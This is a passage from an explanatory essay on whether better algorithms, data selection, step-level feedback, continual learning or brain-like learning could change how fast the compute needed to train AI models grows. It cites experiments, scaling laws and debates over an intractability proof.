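Ord also overstates how much compute it takes to reduce loss. He says that halving the loss takes a million times the compute, and he treats the bend in Chinchilla's curve as a sign that loss falls even more slowly than a power law. In both cases he overlooks the floor on the loss, which produces such a bend. But his claim about the constant factor doesn't depend on those figures, and experiments can test it directly.

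### Two changes that altered the slope

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compared the transformer, today's standard design, with the LSTM, which most language models used before 2017. An LSTM reads text in order and carries forward a fixed-size summary, whereas a transformer can look back directly at every earlier token within its window.

They first removed recent improvements from a small transformer, one at a time, and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same loss. Most of the improvements cut compute less than twofold. As in Patel and Han's experiments, the gains overlapped, so all the changes together, including the switch from an LSTM, cut compute 7.9-fold rather than the 21.7-fold predicted by multiplying the separate gains. Adding other researchers' estimates for better data, better tokenization and mixture-of-experts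 designs, which use only part of the network for each token, brought the total to about 76-fold. Epoch AI's earlier study had estimated 22,000-fold for 2012 to 2023, about 290 times as much.

Gundlach and colleagues looked for the missing gains by training each design at several sizes, up to 29 million parameters, and fitting power laws to the reducible loss. The last column below follows from their exponents.

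| Design | Exponent | Compute to halve the reducible loss |
|---|---:|---:|
| LSTM | 0.067 | 31,000× |
| Transformer without later improvements | 0.089 | 2,400× |
| Modern transformer | 0.093 | 1,700× |

These multiples are far above the 30 to 90 times implied by the Chinchilla fits, partly because the text and tokens differ. They are useful for comparing designs, but not for predicting how much compute a frontier model would need.

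When two methods have different exponents, the saving depends on scale. Setting their reducible losses equal gives

C_old / C_new ∝ C_new^(α_new/α_old − 1)

For a modern transformer and an LSTM, the exponent on the right is about 0.39, so each tenfold increase in the transformer's compute multiplies the saving by about 2.4. In the experiments, the saving was 7.9-fold at a reducible loss of 3.4 and 29-fold at 2.5, a lower loss that took more compute to reach. Extrapolating to 2017 compute levels gives a 77-fold saving.

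The second change was a better split between parameters and text. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues advised increasing the number of parameters as C^0.73 and the amount of text only as C^0.27, where C is training compute. Under the Chinchilla law, the error from limited text then shrinks as C^(−0.27 × 0.28), or about C^(−0.076). With the best split, it shrinks as C^(−0.154), an exponent about twice as large. The benefit of switching therefore grows with a developer's compute budget. Switching reduces the compute needed 3.7-fold at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP and, according to the formula that Gundlach and colleagues derive, about 130-fold at 10^26 FLOP.

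They take 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP as the compute level of 2023. Their reconstruction at that level has three parts, which multiply to a total of 3,360-fold:

- moving from LSTMs to transformers with the 2020 split, 352-fold
- moving to the better split, 3.7-fold
- everything else they counted, 2.6-fold

The first two changes together account for 88% of the gain, measured as a share of the logarithm of the total because the savings multiply. Averaged over 11 years, the total gain is a 2.1-fold reduction in compute per year. At that rate, offsetting a tenfold increase in the compute needed takes 3.1 years.

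These results contradict Ord's claim that algorithmic progress has not changed how fast the required compute grows. Moving to the transformer and correcting the split each made the compute needed per halving rise much more slowly. Step 4 of the argument, that no change of method removes the pattern, is also harder to defend, since changes of method have altered the exponent before. But even with the new exponent, each halving takes many times the compute of the one before. Ord's claim also fits network design since 2017 fairly well, because later improvements raised the exponent only from 0.089 to 0.093.

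The size of the gain is much less certain than its direction. The LSTM experiments used less than 10^17 FLOP, so the figures for 2023 extrapolate the fitted lines by about five orders of magnitude. With the loss at 10^16 FLOP held fixed, the total gain would be 485-fold if the gap between the two exponents were 25% smaller, and about 36,000-fold if it were 25% larger. Researchers have also spent years learning how to scale transformers and very little time on LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might scale better. Some earlier studies found little difference in exponents between designs, although one on speech found steeper scaling for transformers. The two changes still account for most of the gain in every variation Gundlach and colleagues tried.

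### Savings that need large compute

Developers who use little compute benefit much less from these methods. At 10^16 FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that a decade of better algorithms may have reduced the compute needed by a factor of only about 20, less than the factor of 32 they attribute to Moore's law, the steady improvement in chips. The developers who saw reductions by factors in the tens of thousands were also increasing their compute very quickly.

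Measured efficiency can therefore rise even when methods don't change. Suppose a developer trains the same mixture-of-experts transformer design every year, with 4.1 times as much compute as the year before. Its efficiency relative to an LSTM rises by about 63% a year, because the gap between the two designs widens with scale, but it stays twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer.

This complicates the calculation that threefold annual savings would offset a tenfold compute requirement in about two years. The threefold rate comes from a period in which compute grew about fourfold a year, and some of the savings came from that growth. If compute stopped growing, for example because the supply of chips or energy was fixed, the advantage of existing methods over older ones would stop widening, and developers would need new inventions to maintain the threefold rate.

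Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) treats the finding as weak evidence that past rates do not predict future ones well. It also concludes that attempts to hold back algorithmic progress will probably fail unless they limit compute too.

How much the savings would slow depends on how much of them comes from better data. In February 2026, Ho observed that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. This is easier to explain by better data than by methods that help only at larger scale. Nobody has measured whether better data changes the exponent for large models, so it's unclear how much of the threefold rate a developer could keep on a flat budget.

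### New models compared with their predecessors

Developers can run comparisons that outsiders can't, but they publish few of them. In April 2026, Meta announced that it could match the capabilities of Llama 4 Maverick, released a year earlier, with less than a tenth of the compute. It had spent nine months rebuilding its pretraining, including the model's design, the optimization method and the choice of data.

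That is faster than threefold a year, but it is one company's comparison with its own earlier work, and some of the gain may have come from adopting methods that competitors already used. Meta also says Muse Spark is significantly more efficient than the leading base models available for comparison, but gives no figure. The tenfold estimate comes from a scaling law fitted to a series of small models. Meta doesn't give the exponents for the old and new methods, so it is unclear whether the saving is a constant factor or grows with compute.

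According to an analysis in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI concentrated on RL and other later training for a smaller model. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models gave about the same gain as using ten times the pretraining compute. Reasoning models use more compute for every answer, however, which offsets part of the saving. Better methods may also partly explain why OpenAI's pretraining loss fell faster in 2026.

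In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), computer scientist Sara Hooker argues that model size is becoming less important. Hooker points out that Llama-3 8B easily outperforms Falcon 180B, and that Aya 23 8B outperforms BLOOM 176B with 4.5% of its parameters. Hooker's plot of two years of results from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking, shows that more and more of the models with over 13 billion parameters scored below the best smaller model.

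Hooker argues that better data and training procedures let developers get more from each unit of compute. Removing duplicates and low-quality text lets a smaller model learn as much, and teaching a model to follow instructions makes it much more useful for little compute. Hooker accepts that returns to compute diminish, but thinks methods affect the pace of progress more. In the later essay *On the Slow Death of Scaling* (2025), Hooker expects future gains to come from reasoning compute, synthetic data and better ways for people to work with AI.

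The number of parameters is a poor guide to compute. Meta trained Llama-3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, compared with 3.5 trillion for Falcon 180B. By the usual formula, 6ND (six times the parameters times the training tokens), Llama-3 8B took about 7 × 10^23 FLOP and Falcon 180B took 3.8 × 10^24. Llama-3 8B therefore used about a fifth of the compute with less than a twentieth of the parameters. The leaderboard chart also compares the best small model with every large one, so some large models would fall short even if size helped a great deal.

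These comparisons put newer small models against older large ones, so they show only that matching an old result now takes much less compute. A developer using the newest methods may still benefit from making a model larger, because in controlled experiments with a single method, more compute keeps lowering the loss.

### What it takes to find better methods

Developers have to test new methods before relying on them, and the tests use compute too. Ostrovsky's figures show that final training runs can be a small part of research and development compute. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's total spending on compute is tripling each year, and Anthropic's is growing somewhat faster. These totals include the cost of serving customers, so they don't show how fast spending on experiments is rising.

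There are good reasons to expect it to rise. A method that pays off only at large scale may look unimpressive on a small model. Training GPT-2 to reason with RL, for example, would probably have been a waste of time. Other methods work on small models but fail on large ones. Ho quotes Alex Paino, who helped to train GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." Even careful researchers can draw wrong conclusions from small models, as the split recommended in 2020 shows. Gundlach and colleagues cite later work that traced the error partly to the models' small size and to leaving out some of their parameters. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a survey that found scaling estimates hard to reproduce, and unreliable when they came from small models.

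Small experiments can identify some better methods. Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs of several sizes, compared the slopes of their scaling curves, and found that transformers scaled better. Their final experiments took three days on eight V100 chips, which Nvidia introduced in 2017. A laboratory can screen methods this way with little compute, then use large runs to check whether an advantage lasts.

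How much AI can speed up this research depends on what limits it. If researchers spend half their time waiting for experiments, instant coding and analysis would only double their speed. But AI might also choose better experiments, and more efficient methods would let researchers run more of them on the same chips.

If AI systems do the research, greater efficiency also provides more or better AI researchers. Models of this feedback use a number r, the return to research effort. Doubling the total research effort so far multiplies efficiency by 2^r. Improvement slows down if r is below 1. If r is above 1, each round of improvement comes faster than the last, which forecasters call a software intelligence explosion.

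Published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. In Ho's view, they contain two large errors in opposite directions. Many are based on efficiency improving threefold a year, and a faster rate would raise r. But they also attribute to research the savings that came from growing training compute, which overstates r. Ho leans against an explosion because compute will probably constrain it, but still gives about a 15% chance to a gain as extreme as 100,000-fold in one year.

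The direct evidence of a speedup in 2026 mostly concerns programming. Epoch AI measured how often contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, completed work that would normally take very high effort. The share of working days with such a contribution rose from about 2% in the second quarter of 2025 to about 8% a year later. Epoch AI reads this fourfold rise as a sign that AI is helping. But the data cover software output for only one product, and a faster programmer doesn't necessarily find more efficient ways to train a model.

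Even if millions of AIs do the research, someone or something has to divide up the work and combine the results. Phil Trammell argues in a July 2026 report for Epoch AI that limits on this coordination could delay very rapid progress after AI has taken over the research.

Better data may be the easiest improvement to automate. Patel and Han report that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt suggested AI systems could test new collections of text by training models on them and comparing the results. Each test would take compute, but small models would be enough for many of them. New material is harder to get than better filters. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) examines several obstacles, including the time needed to collect examples of every kind of job, and concludes that a shortage of data would slow an intelligence explosion but probably not stop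 it.

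## Whether a different way of learning could end the rise in cost

Past changes in method have slowed the rise in the compute needed, but each level of performance still takes many times the compute of the one before. One group of researchers believes it has proved that no method can learn efficiently. If the proof is correct, it rules out a larger change in the future.

### A proof that learning can't produce human-like AI

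van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, argue that it is computationally intractable to build a system with human-like cognition by learning from data. A problem of size n is tractable if some method solves it in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. The time for an intractable problem grows faster than any fixed power. A method that takes 2^n steps, for instance, needs about a thousand steps when n is 10 and about 10^30 when n is 100.

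They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect data and can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. Each situation s is a string of n zeros and ones. Each behaviour belongs to a finite set B, and people in situation s might show any of the behaviours in a smaller set, B_s. Ingenia can draw examples of situations and behaviours from a distribution D, and has to find a program A, no longer than some limit K, for which

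Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

The fraction on the right is the probability that a random choice would be human-like, and ε(n) is the required improvement over that probability. The improvement can be tiny, as long as it shrinks no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. Ingenia only has to succeed with a probability that meets the same condition. Van Rooij and colleagues call this problem AI-by-Learning.

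Their proof relies on a 2022 result by Shuichi Hirahara about a different problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. In that problem, a learner sees strings of n bits, each labelled 0 or 1, and knows in advance that one of two things is true. Either a short, fast program gets every label right, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The learner has to find out which, and Hirahara proved this intractable. The rest of the proof goes as follows:

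1. Suppose that a fast method for AI-by-Learning exists.
2. Give it the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, treating the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours.
3. Test the resulting program on fresh examples. Repeat the whole procedure several times and keep the best program.
4. If the best program clearly beats chance, a perfect program must exist. If it doesn't, there is almost certainly none. The method has therefore solved Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which contradicts Hirahara's result.

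Like most results of this kind, the theorem assumes that no fast method exists for a large family of problems called NP-hard. Nearly all computer scientists believe this, though nobody has proved it.

van Rooij and colleagues conclude that attempts to scale up to situations of human complexity will take an astronomical amount of time and data. Building cognition piece by piece wouldn't help, they add, because a fast way to make the pieces and join them would be a fast way to make the whole. They expect current models to be wrong "in exponentially many situations", however impressive they look. If this is right, step 4 of the argument, that no change of method removes the pattern, greatly understates the problem.

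### Why the proof doesn't settle the matter

*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) identifies a gap in step 2 of the proof. The definition of AI-by-Learning introduces D as a distribution of human behaviour, but the proof lets D be any distribution that a computer can sample quickly. A method could work well on human behaviour and fail on Hirahara's strings, in which case the proof would not reach a contradiction.

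The proof does not depend on the behaviour being human. As Guerzhoy points out, it would also imply that learning to classify the photographs in ImageNet is intractable, yet programs have classified them well since 2012. It would even imply that learning to tell bright images from dark ones is intractable.

If we instead read the theorem as being about methods that must work on every distribution, the proof is valid, but it shows only that some patterns are too hard for any method to learn even though a program can produce them easily. Computer scientists have known this since the 1980s. The standard example is cryptographic functions, which scramble their input so that nobody can work backwards.

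Human behaviour has structure. Chess moves follow the rules of chess, and the situations people see also have regularities. A learner can exploit this structure if it has suitable built-in tendencies, called inductive biases. No learner does better than any other when averaged over every possible problem, but a learner can do much better on the problems that actually arise. Convolutional networks, for example, learn easily from photographs because their design suits the structure of natural images. A proof about human-like AI would have to show that no learner can have inductive biases suited to human behaviour.

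One could try to repair the proof by noting that people can carry out algorithms, including some whose results are too scrambled to learn from. Guerzhoy replies that people usually need pen and paper for this, and that including the written steps in the training data may make the learning problem easier. If the data also include computer code for the algorithm, learning it is probably tractable. Guerzhoy claims to have shown only that the proof doesn't rule out human-level AI, not that it is achievable.

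Gwern's *Complexity no Bar to AI* gives broader reasons to doubt that intractability results limit practical ability. It answers an earlier argument by the writer Ramez Naam that most interesting problems get harder so steeply that smarter machines would gain little. Many intractability results concern the hardest possible cases, but people mostly need to solve typical ones. Finding the shortest tour of a set of cities is NP-hard, yet researchers have solved it exactly for as many as 85,900 cities and come within 0.05% of the best possible length for 1.9 million. Go is also formally hard, yet computers play it far better than people.

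Complexity theory also ignores constant factors, so two systems that face the same steep growth in computation can differ a thousandfold in speed. A small advantage can matter a great deal. Gwern calculates that a chess program rated 476 Elo points above Magnus Carlsen's peak would win about 94% of single games but 99.8% of five-game matches.

Accepting an approximate answer makes the tour problem much easier, but this doesn't count against the theorem, because AI-by-Learning already accepts a program that barely beats chance. The point about hardest cases does count against it, and is essentially Guerzhoy's objection in another form.

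The theorem leaves intact the principle that no method can learn everything efficiently, so an efficient learner must start with tendencies that suit its subject. It has no bearing on whether today's exponents can improve. In the Chinchilla fits, compute grows as a fixed power of the reduction in error, so today's language models already learn tractably in the theorem's terms, even if nobody can afford to halve the error a few more times. We have to look at particular methods to find out whether that power could be lower.

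### Choosing what to train on

One candidate is to train on carefully chosen examples instead of everything available. In *Beyond neural scaling laws*, Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022) worked out how this could make error fall faster than a power law, using a simple learner that has to find the boundary between two classes. With random examples, the error is proportional to 1 divided by the number of examples. Most examples lie far from the boundary, and the learner soon classifies them correctly, so it learns less from each new one.

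Examples near the boundary are harder and more informative. If the developer keeps only these, and keeps a smaller fraction of the collection as it grows, each retained example still supplies the same amount of new information. The error then falls exponentially, so each halving takes about the same number of additional examples instead of a doubling of the total.

Data selection could greatly reduce the extra compute needed to improve language models. If it made the text term of the Chinchilla law shrink exponentially as text is added, and left the parameter term alone, halving the reducible loss would take hardly any more text. Compute would then have to grow only with the number of parameters, by a factor of about 7 to 12 instead of 30 to 90. This estimate leaves out the compute needed to collect and rank a much larger pool of text.

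Two conditions make the exponential improvement hard to achieve. First, the developer has to keep reducing the fraction of examples it keeps, because any fixed fraction eventually brings back the original exponent. Second, the ranking must be almost perfect. In the theory, the developer ranks examples using a rough first guess at the boundary. If that guess is off by 10 degrees, keeping less than 24% of a large collection brings no further benefit. At 20 degrees the limit is 46%. Below these limits, the power law returns.

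Sorscher and colleagues tested the idea on image classifiers, using SVHN (photographs of house numbers), CIFAR-10 (small pictures) and ImageNet. On all three, the error fell faster than a power law over the range they tested. Most existing ways of ranking examples worked poorly on ImageNet, and the best ones let the researchers discard only about 20% of the photographs without losing accuracy. But a model already trained on a large image collection needed only 10% of CIFAR-10 to match the result from all of it.

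However, a later analysis, *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023), argues that ranking examples by a score generally fails when a developer keeps about 30% or less of the data. An exponential improvement requires keeping ever smaller fractions, so such methods could not beat the power law for long.

Experiments on language models cover much more compute and have not shown an exponential improvement. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes BETR, a method that ranks web documents by their similarity to questions from standard benchmarks. Its developers trained more than 500 models and fitted scaling laws from 10^19 to 10^22 FLOP. To reach the same average score, training on the whole pool took 4.7 times as much compute as training on the top-ranked documents, and training on data selected by an already good filter took about twice as much.

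Some of the 4.7-fold saving came from choosing text that resembled the tests. The saving ranged from 1.8-fold on one benchmark to 10.4-fold on another. On other benchmarks, the resulting model scored 44.2, compared with 46.3 for a model trained on text chosen with the older filter.

Larger models also needed looser selection. Keeping the top 3% of documents worked best at 10^20 FLOP, and the fitted trend gives the top 30% at 10^23. An exponential improvement would instead require the retained fraction to shrink as models grow.

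Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, tested how far this trend continues. They took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, and made five filtered versions of it, the strictest of which kept 2.1% of the text. They then trained models of different sizes for many passes over each version. Filtering helped the smallest models throughout training, but for models with 330 million or more parameters, the unfiltered text eventually gave a lower loss than any filtered version.

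With enough compute, a model learns most of what it can from good text, and then even poor text adds something new. One large model, with 330 million parameters, improved when Mohri and colleagues added documents whose words they had shuffled into random order. They suggest that a large model can handle poor text without disturbing what it has learned from good text, whereas a small model lacks the capacity.

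For a full archive of 240 trillion tokens, training without filtering is estimated to become better than using one standard filter at around 10^30 FLOP, about 2,000 times the compute of Grok 4. The exact figure is doubtful because it comes from experiments on samples of at most 10 billion tokens. Filtering remains worthwhile below that threshold, but if unfiltered data does eventually become better, the factor by which filtering reduces the compute needed shrinks with scale and eventually disappears. Data selection has therefore changed the scaling exponent only in small image experiments. For language models, the measured benefit is a constant factor at best.

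### Feedback on every step

Reinforcement learning usually provides at most one bit of information for a whole attempt, and feedback on each step or token could provide much more. The benefit should grow with the task's length. The table shows the average amount of work per success for a model that gets each step right 90% of the time, if any mistake ruins the attempt.

| Steps in the task | Pass rate | Steps taken per success |
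|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 35% | 29 |
| 50 | 0.5% | 9,700 |
| 100 | 0.003% | 3.8 million |

If the model is scored only at the end, a task ten times as long takes about 130,000 times as much work per success. Feedback on each step identifies a mistake about every ten steps, however long the task is. Better feedback could therefore change how fast the work grows with task length, as well as reducing the work by a constant factor. The example exaggerates the difference, because developers can start with short tasks and models can often recover from mistakes.

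The difficulty is finding reliable feedback. In distillation, the teacher model provides it. The version closest to reinforcement learning is on-policy distillation. The student model writes its own attempt, the teacher gives a probability for every possible next token at each point, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The student therefore gets corrections for the mistakes it actually makes.

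In its 2025 technical report on the Qwen3 models, the Chinese company Alibaba compared the compute used by two training methods, starting from the same model with 8 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning took 17,920 GPU-hours and raised the model's score on the AIME math test from 55.0% to 67.6%. On-policy distillation took 1,800 GPU-hours and raised it from 55.0% to 74.4%. Distillation thus gave a better result with about a tenth of the GPU-hours, but this excludes the compute used to train the teacher model. The comparison also covers only one model at one compute budget, so we can't tell whether the saving would grow with scale.

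A developer at the frontier has no stronger model to use as a teacher. Self-distillation tries to do without one by giving one copy of a model extra information and using that copy to teach another. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) give the teacher an expert's demonstration of the task. The student attempts the task without seeing the demonstration, and training moves its token probabilities towards the teacher's. The method needs only a demonstration that the model can understand and imitate, not a scoring rule.

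*Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) describes two other methods. One gives the teacher copy known correct answers, and the other, called SDPO, gives it feedback such as error messages. Error messages are especially promising for software, because a computer produces them automatically and they often identify the faulty line. Such feedback is less help with a business plan or a scientific theory, where a mistake may not show for years.

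Shenfeld and colleagues found that their method taught new skills and knowledge more accurately than ordinary training on the same demonstrations. This is good evidence that a model can teach itself something when it has the right information. It doesn't show how the compute needed grows as ability increases, which would take runs at several scales. So far, richer feedback has a measured constant saving in compute. It could plausibly also slow the growth in compute on long tasks, but this is untested.

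### Learning during use

Most models stop learning when training ends. A model can use the information in a conversation, but its parameters stay the same, so the next user starts with the same model. Continual learning would let a model keep improving from its work, as an employee does.

The main obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on something new tends to damage what the model learned before. Developers can prevent this by mixing old material into the new training, which takes extra compute. Suppose a developer adds ten equal batches of knowledge one at a time, and trains on each new batch together with all the earlier ones. The total is 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 batches of training, compared with 10 if the model never forgot. For k batches, eliminating forgetting would reduce the total from k(k+1)/2 to k, so the saving grows as the developer adds more. Real savings would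 be smaller, because developers seldom repeat everything.

Self-distillation is one of the more promising remedies. Shenfeld and colleagues used it to teach a single model several skills in sequence, without any decline in performance on the earlier ones. Ordinary training on demonstrations caused much more forgetting. Self-distillation probably causes less because the model learns from text it generated itself, so each update changes its behaviour less.

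Learning during use could also shorten training if paying customers' work supplied the attempts. Writing attempts took 50% to 76% of the time for each RL update in the tests described earlier, so training without that step would take about a quarter to half as long. This would reduce training time by a constant factor, and only part of the reduction would be achievable in practice, since customers rarely provide a reliable score and may not want a company to train on their work.

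Neither kind of saving shows that a model would need less compute to halve its error on a particular subject. Continual learning might reduce that compute too, for example by focusing training on the mistakes a model still makes, but experiments so far have tested whether models retain their skills, not how error falls as compute increases.

### What the human brain shows about data

People are the best evidence that a learner can manage with far less data than language models use. Children hear an estimated 2 million to 11 million words a year, so 100 million words by the early teens is a reasonable figure. Llama-3 8B was trained on roughly 11 trillion words, about 100,000 times as many.

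Today's method could not produce a good language model from as little language as a child encounters. Under the Chinchilla constants published in 2022, even an infinitely large model would have a loss of about 3.9 after one pass through that much text (130 million tokens), twice the loss predicted for Chinchilla itself. This estimate extrapolates far below the smallest amount of text in the original experiments, but the general conclusion is safe.

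The comparison is still not quite fair, because a model learns facts about thousands of subjects and dozens of languages, which no child does. People are also worse than even small language models at predicting the next token, and the scaling law describes performance on that task. Their advantage is that they learn to reason, plan and do a new job from little experience. Children also see, touch and experiment, which gives them a great deal of information besides words. Sight can't be essential, though, because blind children learn to speak and reason too.

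The size of the human genome limits how much evolution can have passed on to a child, which weakens the common reply that evolution did much of the learning before birth. The genome has about 3 billion letters, each worth two bits, so it holds about 750 megabytes. The parameters of Llama-3 8B take up about 16 gigabytes, more than 20 times as much. The brain has something like 100 trillion connections, so the genome can't specify the strength of each one, and children must learn most of the details themselves.

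But a small amount of inherited information can greatly reduce the data needed for learning. In the simulation by Thompson and colleagues, knowing which ten of 1,000 possible causes mattered cut the number of observations needed by a factor of 100. Specifying those ten causes takes only about 78 bits, or ten bytes. The genome has plenty of room for useful tendencies, such as attending to faces and voices, and for an efficient way of learning from them. The reply about evolution is therefore probably right that people don't start from nothing.

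The brain is still relevant to AI. If evolution supplied a compact set of tendencies rather than a huge store of knowledge, developers could in principle find a similar set and reuse it in every model. Guerzhoy's objection matters most here, because a learner with suitable tendencies can succeed where a general one would fail. But evolution took hundreds of millions of years and vast numbers of animals to produce those tendencies, and nobody knows how much compute an equivalent search would take.

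Learning from less data does not necessarily take less compute. The researcher Joe Carlsmith estimated in 2020 that about 10^15 FLOP per second would probably be enough to match the brain, with plausible values from 10^13 to 10^17. Over twenty years, 10^15 FLOP per second adds up to about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, which is nearly the same as Chinchilla used and about 800 times less than Grok 4 used. The brain's advantage in compute is therefore probably much smaller than its advantage in the number of words it learns from. At the top of Carlsmith's range, the brain would use only about eight times less compute than Grok 4.

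We can't tell from the human brain whether a machine that learned the same way would have a better exponent, because one kind of learner gives only one point on the chart, and a line of any slope can pass through one point. Other species might supply more points. Gwern lists 71 million neurons for a house mouse, 760 million for a cat and 86 billion for a person, and suspects that each added neuron brought a smaller gain. But we can't measure the slope without a common test of how well mice, cats and people learn.
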